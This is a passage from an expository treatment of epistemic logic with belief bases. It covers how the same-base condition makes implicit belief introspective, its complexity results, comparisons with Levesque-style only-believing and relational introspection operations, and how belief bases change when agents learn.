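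The axiom △ᵢα → □ᵢα is enough, although it covers only one direction of the definition, that an accessible state makes everything in the agent's base true. The definition also requires every state in U where her whole base is true to be accessible, and no axiom expresses this. Lorini's completeness proof shows why none is needed. Suppose an agent in a finite model with bases accesses only some of the worlds that make her base true. We choose an atomic sentence that occurs nowhere in the model or in the formula under study, make it true at exactly the worlds she accesses, and add it to her base. Her base is now true at exactly those worlds, and the formula keeps its truth value.

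The same device turns the three-world counterexample to axiom 4 into a belief-base model. As before, p is "my brother is honest" and is true only at v. Let q be a new atomic sentence, true only at u:

| World | State | Accesses |
|---|---|---|
| w | ({p}, ∅) | v |
| v | ({q}, {p}) | u |
| u | ({q}, {q}) | u |

We can thus represent the woman in that example with a belief base as well as a diagram. Lorini proves more generally that a formula with □ but not △ is valid in belief-base models exactly when it is valid in all Kripke models, and valid under belief correctness exactly when it is valid in all reflexive ones. So deriving the arrows from belief bases adds no law of implicit belief, but it lets us trace each arrow, and each failure of an axiom, to particular sentences that the agent does or does not hold. In the case of q this explains little, since we chose that sentence only to produce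 the arrows we wanted.

Vardi's question about the set of worlds also remains partly open, because the modeller still chooses U. Lorini shows that this choice does not affect the logic of □, since the same formulas are valid when U contains every state as for all contexts. The choice does matter once we add an operator for "only believing", which specifies everything an agent believes, because more formulas are then valid when U contains every state than for all contexts.

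The compact description makes it harder to check whether a formula is true. In an ordinary Kripke model, a computer can do this in time that grows polynomially with the size of the model and the formula. Lorini proves that the task becomes PSPACE-hard when the input consists of belief bases and the context is implicit. We no longer have to write down 5.5 × 10²³ deals, but a program may need a very long time to reason about them. Lorini and Romero show that deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is PSPACE-complete with or without the two restrictions.

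Lorini left axioms 4 (positive introspection) and 5 (negative introspection) out of the 2018 logic because there was no consensus about them. Hintikka had accepted positive introspection for belief but rejected negative introspection, and Andrew Jones had argued against both. In Lorini's view, everyone accepts K and D for implicit belief. The 2020 journal article *Rethinking epistemic logic with belief bases* adds variants with different forms of introspection.

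### Other ways of deriving implicit belief

An agent with one contradiction in her base implicitly believes everything, and several authors have changed the derivation to avoid this. *Graded Distributed Belief* (Lorini and Rozplokhas, 2025) gives each formula in a base a weight. A state is accessible to degree k if the formulas in the base that are false there have a total weight of at most k. Degree 0 is the original relation. Suppose an agent's base contains p with weight 2 and p → q with weight 1. She implicitly believes q to degree 0 but not to degree 1, because q doesn't follow without p → q. She still believes p to degree 1. The paper applies the same idea to groups by adding up their members' weights, and measures a group's disagreement by how much it would have to give up to become consistent.

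Galema derives the explicit beliefs themselves from evidence, following earlier work by Gogoladze. In Gogoladze's system, a conflict in the evidence doesn't change the agent's explicit beliefs until she notices it. Suppose her evidence consists of p and p → ⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction. She explicitly believes both, and so implicitly believes everything. When she notices the conflict, we add ⊥ to her evidence and find the largest sets of evidence that omit ⊥ and are closed under modus ponens as far as her evidence extends. One such set contains p and the other contains p → ⊥. She explicitly believes only what all these sets have in common, so she gives up both sentences and her beliefs become consistent.

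Galema adds a record of how the agent reached each sentence. If t is a justification for φ → ψ and s is one for φ, then t·s is a justification for ψ. When a contradiction appears, she can trace it to the premises that produced it. The belief base determines which worlds are accessible, and these records show where its sentences came from.

Another proposal, presented at a workshop in July 2026, does not use accessible states. Gutsche's *A Closure-Based Semantics for Inconsistency Tolerant Agents* gives each agent a closure function, which takes a set of sentences and returns everything that agent can infer from it. The output must include the original sentences, adding sentences to the input must not remove any from the output, and applying the function a second time must add nothing. The function can otherwise be as weak or unusual as we like.

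In Gutsche's example, Alice thinks that a restaurant is cheap and that no restaurant is both cheap and expensive. She also thinks that Bob finds cheap whatever she finds cheap, and that whatever Bob calls cheap is expensive by her standards. These beliefs are inconsistent, but the contradiction appears only if she combines the last two. If her closure function never combines them, she can keep discussing restaurants with Bob without believing every proposition.

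Gutsche reports that Kripke models correspond exactly to the special case where every agent's deductive abilities are complete. Even then, the agents need not be introspective. The rule that applying these abilities a second time adds nothing resembles positive introspection, but it means only that the agent has finished drawing her conclusions, which need not include "I believe p".

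## Making belief introspective by holding the belief base fixed

In Lorini's belief-base models, an agent can be unsure what she believes because her base may differ between the states she leaves open. Lorini, Perrotin and Schwarzentruber, in *Epistemic Actions*, prevent this by adding a second clause to the definition of accessibility. State S accesses state S′ for agent i if and only if:

- every formula in her base at S is true at S′, and
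- her base at S′ is the same as her base at S.

The first clause is the original definition, and the second is the same-base condition. This condition is credited to *Rethinking epistemic logic with belief bases*, which has introspective variants for explicit belief, implicit belief and both, with complexity results for some of them.

### Why both introspection axioms become valid

Let X be the agent's base at S. The set R(S) of states accessible from S consists of the states in U where her base is X and every formula in X is true, so it depends only on X and U. If S′ is in R(S), her base at S′ is also X, so R(S′) = R(S). The accessibility relation is therefore transitive and Euclidean, which makes positive and negative introspection valid for implicit belief.

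The four states with one agent and one atomic sentence, p ("there is a party tonight"), now look like this:

| State | Accesses | p | □p | □□p | □¬□p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ({p}, ∅) | ({p}, {p}) | false | true | true | false |
| ({p}, {p}) | ({p}, {p}) | true | true | true | false |
| (∅, {p}) | (∅, {p}) and (∅, ∅) | true | false | false | true |
| (∅, ∅) | (∅, {p}) and (∅, ∅) | false | false | false | true |

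Transitivity used to fail because ({p}, ∅) accessed (∅, {p}), which accessed (∅, ∅). Requiring the base to stay fixed removes the first arrow, because the agent's base is {p} in the first state and empty in the second. Euclideanness used to fail because (∅, ∅) accessed both itself and ({p}, {p}). The arrow to ({p}, {p}) is now gone for the same reason.

Even with the same-base condition, the relation is not reflexive. A state in U still accesses itself exactly when every formula in the agent's base is true there. At ({p}, ∅) the agent still wrongly believes that there is a party, but she now believes that she believes it, so the first two rows have the same structure as the original rain example. She also believes □p → p at every state, because every accessible state accesses itself.

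The relation need not be serial either. Suppose U lacks ({p}, {p}), as in the earlier case where any party would surprise her. Before we added the same-base condition, she believed Moore's sentence at ({p}, ∅). With the condition, this state accesses nothing, so she believes everything there. She has noticed that she believes there is a party, which conflicts with the common ground, and the model does not determine which belief she should give up.

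We must still add global consistency to make axiom D valid. This is now easier to check for a single agent, because every accessible state accesses itself. If the agent has an accessible state, then each state it reaches also has one. Under the original definition, the agent with the base {△p, △¬p} had accessible states, but no state was accessible from them.

A construction by Lorini and colleagues shows that the condition adds no laws for □ beyond those of K45. Take a finite Kripke model in which every agent's relation is transitive and Euclidean. Give each world a name, a new atomic sentence true only there. Let an agent's base at w contain a single sentence, the disjunction of the names of the worlds in R(w), or a contradiction if there are none. If w accesses v, then R(v) = R(w), so her base is the same at both. The disjunction is true at exactly the worlds in R(w), so the new definition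 recovers the original relation. Any formula without △ that fails in the Kripke model therefore also fails in a belief-base model that meets the same-base condition.

### Beliefs about explicit beliefs

The same-base condition also makes two principles about explicit belief valid:

- △ᵢα → □ᵢ△ᵢα: whoever explicitly believes α implicitly believes that she does.
- ¬△ᵢα → □ᵢ¬△ᵢα: whoever does not explicitly believe α implicitly believes that she does not.

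Both principles follow because α is in her base at an accessible state exactly when it is in her base now. Conversely, if S accesses a state where her base is different, some α is in one base but not the other, and one of the two principles fails at S for that α. A single model is enough here because △ᵢα describes the base directly, whereas matching axioms 4 and 5 with properties of a relation required considering every valuation on a frame.

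The agent's explicit beliefs do not become introspective. Someone whose base is {p} does not explicitly believe that she explicitly believes p, because △p is not in her base.

*Base-based Model Checking for Multi-Agent Only Believing (long version)* gives an example that shows how much an agent gains. Three committee members, whom we can call Ann, Bob and Carol, each vote in secret for one of three candidates. Nobody may vote for a co-author. Ann has written papers with candidate 1, Bob with candidate 2 and Carol with candidate 3. Every candidate with at least one vote gets an interview. Ann and Carol vote for candidate 2, and Bob votes for candidate 3. Each member's belief base contains the rules, the result and that member's own vote.

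Ann can work out how everyone voted. Nobody voted for candidate 1, and Bob could not vote for candidate 2, so he voted for candidate 3. Carol could not vote for candidate 3, so she voted for candidate 2. Bob works out Carol's vote in the same way, but he cannot tell whether Ann voted for candidate 2 or 3, since both already have a vote.

Suppose U contains every state. Under the original definition, Ann believes that Bob voted for candidate 3 but does not believe that she believes it, because she considers possible some states where the votes are the same but her base is empty. Bob has no belief about which of the two candidates Ann chose, and does not believe that he lacks one. Under the same-base condition, Ann believes that she has worked out Bob's vote, and Bob believes that he has not worked out Ann's, without any sentence being added to either base.

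### What the agent believes about other people

The same-base condition fixes only the agent's own base. In the committee example, nothing in Ann's base concerns what Bob believes, so his base can be anything at the states she considers possible. As a result, she does not even believe that he believes the rules.

In a second version of the example, Ann's base also includes the statement that Bob explicitly believes the rules and the result. She then implicitly believes that he believes Carol voted for candidate 2, as she would under the original definition. Under the same-base condition, she also believes that he believes that he believes it, because the condition applies to Bob at every state, including those that only Ann considers possible. The agents therefore take each other to be introspective.

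Ann still does not believe that Bob is unsure how she voted, because in some of the states she considers possible, his base also contains the sentence that she voted for candidate 2. She could add to her own base that he does not explicitly believe this sentence, but he might still explicitly believe the sentence conjoined with itself.

If U contains every state, no finite, consistent base would make Ann believe that Bob does not implicitly believe a given p. Under the original definition, the argument from long conjunctions showed that an agent could not be sure of her own ignorance. That argument still applies to Bob's base, but not to Ann's own, because adding a conjunction would change her base, which the new definition holds fixed.

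Ann can also be wrong about Bob without becoming inconsistent. Suppose her base is {△₂q} and Bob, agent 2, does not explicitly believe q. The actual state is then inaccessible to her, but states where Bob does explicitly believe q remain accessible. A comparable mistake about her own explicit beliefs would make her inconsistent.

### Mistakes about one's own base

Suppose again that U contains every state. An agent's base is consistent if it leaves at least one state accessible. Under the original definition, all five of these bases are consistent:

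| Base | Consistent with the same-base condition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| {p, △p} | yes | she explicitly believes p, as she thinks |
| {¬△p} | yes | she does not explicitly believe p, as she thinks |
| {△p} | no | she thinks she explicitly believes p, but does not |
| {p, ¬△p} | no | she thinks she does not explicitly believe p, but does |
| {p ∧ q, △p} | no | her base contains p ∧ q, but not p by itself |

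In the third row, an accessible state would have to make △p true, so her base there would have to contain p. But her base there must be {△p}, which does not contain p. The other two failures have the same cause. To test any base X, we count each claim △ᵢα about her own base as true if α is in X and false otherwise, and check whether all the formulas in X can be true together.

A false belief about one's own base thus leads to believing everything. This result is harsh for the man who rewrote his will but told everyone that he was cured. Suppose his base contains both "the illness has returned" and "I do not explicitly believe that the illness has returned". The original definition describes him as wrong about himself, but adding the same-base condition means that he also believes every unrelated falsehood.

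Some of this harshness comes from the axioms. A consistent agent who satisfies axioms 4 and 5 cannot believe that she believes p unless she does believe p, so no version of KD45 can describe someone with false implicit beliefs about her own implicit beliefs. But the last row of the table is harsher than the axioms require, because the agent there does implicitly believe p and is mistaken only about which sentence she has stored.

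Axioms 4 and 5 also hold under a weaker condition, which requires the agent's base at S′ to be true at exactly the same states as her base at S but lets it consist of different sentences. Which states are accessible then depends only on where her base is true, so the same states are accessible from S and S′. An agent with the base {p ∧ q, △p} is now consistent, because she leaves open states where her base also contains p. An agent with the base {p, ¬△p} is also consistent, because she leaves open states where her base contains p ∧ p instead of p.

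The base {△p} is still inconsistent. Any accessible state would have p in the agent's base, and that base would be false wherever p is false, but {△p} is true at some states where p is false. Under this weaker condition, the agent is right about the content of her beliefs but can be wrong about how they are worded. The principle ¬△ᵢα → □ᵢ¬△ᵢα no longer holds, because it fails for the agent with the base {p ∧ q, △p}.

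### Which implicit beliefs can disappear

The same-base condition can only remove accessible states. A formula without □ has the same truth value at a state whatever the accessibility relation, so if it was true at all the states accessible to an agent, it is true at all those that remain. The agent therefore keeps every such implicit belief and may gain others.

The same-base condition can remove beliefs about implicit beliefs. Under the original definition, the agent at ({p}, ∅) left open (∅, {p}) and ({p}, {p}). She did not believe at either state that she believed there was a party, so □□p was false at both, and at ({p}, ∅) she believed ¬□□p. With the same-base condition, she leaves open only ({p}, {p}), where □□p is now true, so she no longer believes ¬□□p. This seems right, since that belief was about a failure of introspection that she no longer has.

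### Closing the base under introspection

We could instead make the agent introspective by requiring her base to contain △α for every α in it and ¬△α for every α not in it. The original definition already requires every accessible state to make these sentences true, so her base contains the same formulas there as in the current state, and the same-base condition holds automatically.

However, no finite base satisfies this requirement, because the base must contain either α or ¬△α for each of infinitely many formulas α. An engineer can store the base {p} in a robot and get introspection from the definition of accessibility, but cannot store the infinite closure of {p}.

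Closing a base can also turn true beliefs into false ones. An agent with the base {p, ¬△△p} explicitly believes p and also explicitly believes that she does not explicitly believe that she explicitly believes p. The second belief is true because △p is not in her base. Closing her base adds △p, which makes ¬△△p false. The same-base condition avoids this because it leaves her explicit beliefs unchanged, and under it her beliefs are consistent.

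A richer language makes it possible for a finite base to give positive introspection about a single sentence. Lorini and Rapion (2022), in *Logical Theories of Collective Attitudes and the Belief Base Perspective*, study what a group explicitly believes in common, such as that there is a box on the table they are all sitting at. They write this as ▽α and define it as true when every member's base contains both α and ▽α itself.

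In a group of one, an agent with the base {p, ▽p} believes p, believes that she believes p, and so on at every level, even under the original definition. This is because ▽p is true at every accessible state, so her base there also contains p and ▽p, and the same holds at every state accessible from there. Without ▽, her base would need another sentence for each further level. Adding ▽p does not help with negative introspection, because her base at accessible states may still contain other sentences.

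### Keeping only the second clause

In an interpreted system, one state is accessible from another exactly when the agent has the same local state in both. If we treat her belief base as her local state, we keep the same-base condition but drop the requirement that her beliefs be true at accessible states. Accessibility is then an equivalence relation, so □ satisfies S5.

However, □ no longer represents belief. At ({p}, {p}) the agent would leave open ({p}, ∅), where her base is the same but there is no party. She would explicitly believe that there is a party without implicitly believing it, contrary to △ᵢα → □ᵢα. The sentences in her base would only distinguish it from other bases, and their meaning would not affect what she leaves open.

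This relation is better suited to knowledge. The states with a given base form a cell, and the states in that cell where the whole base is true are the ones compatible with her beliefs. The models that combined fallible belief with fully introspective knowledge have the same structure, so a belief-base model can represent both attitudes. She knows whatever is true at every state in U where she has her present base. If U contains every state, she knows what is in her base but nothing about parties, since any combination of outward facts can accompany any base. Her knowledge of the world therefore depends entirely on which states the modeller leaves out of U.

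The two relations coincide under belief correctness, because if her base is the same at S′ as at S, it is true at S′ and the first clause adds nothing. When we removed ({p}, ∅) from the four-state model, the original relation was still not transitive. Adding the same-base condition makes it an equivalence relation on the remaining three states, which gives S5.

### Holding a set of worlds fixed

Logics in the tradition that began with Hector Levesque's logic of only knowing represent an agent's beliefs separately from the world. In *A Logic of Limited Belief with Introspection Based on Possible Worlds*, Lakemeyer and Levesque (2026) evaluate a formula at a pair consisting of a world w, which settles the facts other than the agent's beliefs, and a set of worlds e, which represents what the agent believes. In the simplest version, Bφ is true at such a pair if φ is true at e and w′ for every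 w′ in e. Because e stays the same when we move from w to w′, a belief operator inside φ refers to the same worlds as the one outside it, and both introspection axioms follow. The converse of negative introspection, B¬Bφ → ¬Bφ, fails only if e is empty.

If we take e to be the set of worlds where an agent's base is true, this gives the same implicit beliefs as the same-base condition, provided that there is only one agent, her base concerns only outward facts, and U contains every state. The logic also has an operator for "only believing", which applies to a sentence when e contains exactly the worlds where that sentence is true. The operator is needed because "she believes p" leaves open whether she also believes q, whereas "she believes only p" implies that she does not. A belief base serves the same purpose by listing everything she explicitly believes.

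The two methods differ more when there are several agents. One fixed set of worlds cannot represent Ann's uncertainty about what Bob believes, because the worlds specify only outward facts, not his beliefs. According to *Base-based Model Checking for Multi-Agent Only Believing (long version)*, extending only knowing to several agents proved difficult. One version needed an infinite model built from maximal consistent sets, and later ones used quite unusual definitions. Belief-base models include Bob's belief base as another part of the state.

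Lakemeyer and Levesque apply the idea to an agent who is not logically omniscient. Their worlds can support both an atomic sentence and its negation, so the agent does not notice contradictions at first. Beliefs come in numbered levels, and each level removes some of these worlds. Moving up a level corresponds to one round of resolution, the rule that infers "a or b" from "p or a" and "not p or b".

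Suppose the agent has been told only "p or q" and "not p or q". At level 0 she does not believe q, and she believes that she does not believe it at that level. At level 1 she has combined the two sentences and believes q, and she believes that she did not believe it at level 0. At level 0 she has no opinion about whether she believes q at level 1. She does not even believe that she either does or doesn't, since she cannot find out without doing the level 1 reasoning.

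This answers the objection to negative introspection based on undecidable theories, because an agent at level k only has to recognise what she has not reached after k rounds. Lakemeyer and Levesque prove that a computer can work out her beliefs at a fixed level, including nested ones, in time polynomial in the number of sentences she has been told, as long as each sentence and the question are short.

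Surprisingly, this result depends on her not having to rule out that her beliefs may turn out to be inconsistent. If the logic guarantees that they are consistent, then at level 0 she believes "I will not believe ¬ψ at level 1" exactly when ψ follows from what she has been told. She would then need unlimited logical ability to answer a seemingly easy question about what she will believe.

### Adding and removing arrows

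In a Kripke model without belief bases, one can try to make belief introspective by changing the accessibility relation directly. Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada (2019), in *Introspection as an Action in Relational Models*, treat introspection as an action by the agent that changes the model. Their first operation adds every arrow needed to make the relation transitive. This makes the agent positively introspective, but sometimes she loses the knowledge she was supposed to reflect on.

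In their example, p is true at w and v and false at u. At w the agent knows p, but she considers v possible, and u is accessible from v. When the operation adds an arrow from w to u, she stops knowing p. Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada call this a pessimistic view of introspection, in which an agent who knows p without knowing that she knows it discovers that she did not really know p.

Adding the arrows needed for Euclideanness works better for ignorance. If she does not know some outward fact, then afterwards she still does not know it, and she knows that she does not. But this operation too can destroy knowledge. Suppose she knows p at w, and some other world x accesses both w and a world u where p is false. Euclideanness then requires an arrow from w to u, so she stops knowing p at w because of x, a world she may not even consider possible at w.

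To avoid such losses, their later operation works on one sentence at a time and deletes every arrow from a world where that sentence is true to a world where it is false. In the example, it deletes the arrow from v to u, so at w she still knows p and now also knows that she knows it.

The same-base condition likewise only removes arrows, but it can remove too many if U is small. This happens in the belief-base model of the woman who believed that her brother was honest, but believed that she believed the opposite. No state in that model combines the base {p} with an honest brother, so under the same-base condition her actual state, ({p}, ∅), accesses nothing, and she believes everything.

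We can repair this by adding the state ({p}, {p}) to U. She then leaves open only that state, where her brother is honest and she believes that he is. So she still believes he is honest, and now she also correctly believes that she believes this. In a Kripke model we had to choose which arrows to change, whereas here the definition determines the arrows once U contains the states that her base describes.

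### The cost of computing introspective beliefs

Checking whether a formula is true in a belief-base model requires only polynomial memory. The method in *Base-based Model Checking for Multi-Agent Only Believing (long version)* assumes that each agent's base comes from a fixed finite vocabulary of formulas, and U contains every state with such bases. The program represents a state as a string of bits that record which formulas are in each agent's base and which atomic sentences are true. To evaluate □ᵢφ, it goes through the possible strings one at a time, without storing them all, and tests whether each represents an accessible state. With the same-base condition, it must also compare the bits for agent i's base in the current state and the state being tested, which takes very little time.

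The paper also translates the problem into propositional logic with quantifiers over truth values, for which efficient programs exist. The translation has a separate set of variables for each level of nesting. Let x(△ᵢα, k) be the variable for "α is in agent i's base" at level k. To express the original definition of accessibility, we write one implication for each α in her vocabulary: if x(△ᵢα, k) is true, then α is true at level k + 1. The same-base condition adds one biconditional for each α:

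x(△ᵢα, k) ↔ x(△ᵢα, k + 1)

The number of additions for each occurrence of □ᵢ equals the size of agent i's vocabulary, so the translation remains polynomial in length and the problem remains in PSPACE.

For a single agent, introspection makes the task much easier. Any formula of the form △α or □ψ has the same truth value at the actual state and at every accessible one, so we can work from the inside outwards. First we check whether each α is in the agent's belief base and replace △α with "true" or "false" accordingly. Next we take some □ψ with no other □ inside it and use a propositional solver to check whether her base and ¬ψ can be true together. If they can, □ψ is false, and otherwise it is true. We replace □ψ with that value and repeat, running the solver once for each □ in the formula. Lakemeyer and Levesque remove nested beliefs in a similar way.

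The same-base condition also makes it easier to decide whether a formula is satisfiable. Under the original definition, this problem is PSPACE-complete even for one agent, as Lorini and Rapion note. With the same-base condition it is NP-complete, by the same kind of pruning that worked for KD45. We discard the states we do not need, then delete from the agent's base every sentence that does not occur in the formula. The remaining states still share one base, and its sentences are still true at the accessible states, so every part of the formula keeps its truth value.

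With two or more agents neither shortcut works, because Bob's base can vary across the states that Ann leaves open.

### Learning something new

So far the agent's base has stayed as it was. To represent learning, Lorini and his co-authors write [+ᵢα]φ for "φ is true after agent i adds α to her base", with U and everyone else's base unchanged. For the original definition of accessibility, Lorini and Rapion give a simple rule:

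[+ᵢα]□ᵢφ ↔ □ᵢ(α → φ)

After an agent adds α to her belief base, she implicitly believes φ exactly when she already implicitly believed that α implies φ. The rule holds because a new sentence can only rule out states she considered possible.

With the same-base condition, the rule fails when φ is △ᵢα. Suppose there is a party in the four-state model and the agent has no beliefs, so the actual state is (∅, {p}). When she adds p to her base, the state becomes ({p}, {p}), which accesses only itself, so she believes that she explicitly believes p. But before adding p, she did not believe p → △p, because she considered (∅, {p}) possible, and there p is true and △p is false.

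Learning p therefore replaces the options she used to leave open, (∅, {p}) and (∅, ∅), with a new one, ({p}, {p}). Before, she believed that she had no belief about the party, and now she believes that she believes there is one. She is right both times, and she did not have to revise any sentence in her base.

The simple rule still works for ordinary facts, provided that U contains every state and neither her base nor α refers to her own base. Under these conditions, the outward facts she leaves open after learning α are exactly those she left open before that fit α.

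If U is smaller, she may end up with a new base that no state in U has. She would then believe everything, even though what she learned was true and fitted all her earlier beliefs. Lorini and colleagues encounter this problem when they compare belief bases with dynamic epistemic logic, which represents learning by a diagram of the events that agents think may have occurred. For introspective agents, they prove one direction of the comparison only by assuming that U contains every state.

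Their diagrams also show what introspection adds to private learning. Without it, an agent who learns α comes to believe α without coming to believe that she believes it, because she takes the event to be one in which α is true but she thinks nothing has happened. In the introspective version, the event she takes to have happened has an arrow to itself, so she also believes that she has learned α. In both versions, everyone else thinks that nothing has happened.

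Explicit beliefs about one's own ignorance can make an introspective agent's base inconsistent when she learns something new. If her base is {¬△p}, she is right that she does not explicitly believe p. If she then adds p, the base becomes {p, ¬△p}, which is inconsistent, even though p was compatible with everything she believed. An agent with an empty base also implicitly believes that she does not explicitly believe p, but she automatically loses that belief when she learns p. A designer who imposes the same-base condition should therefore leave sentences like ¬△p out of the base.

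Adding even an obvious conclusion to a consistent belief base can make it inconsistent. The base {p ∧ ¬△p} is consistent under the same-base condition, because it contains the conjunction and not p itself. The agent implicitly believes p and correctly believes that she does not believe it explicitly. If she infers p and stores it, ¬△p becomes false and her base becomes inconsistent.
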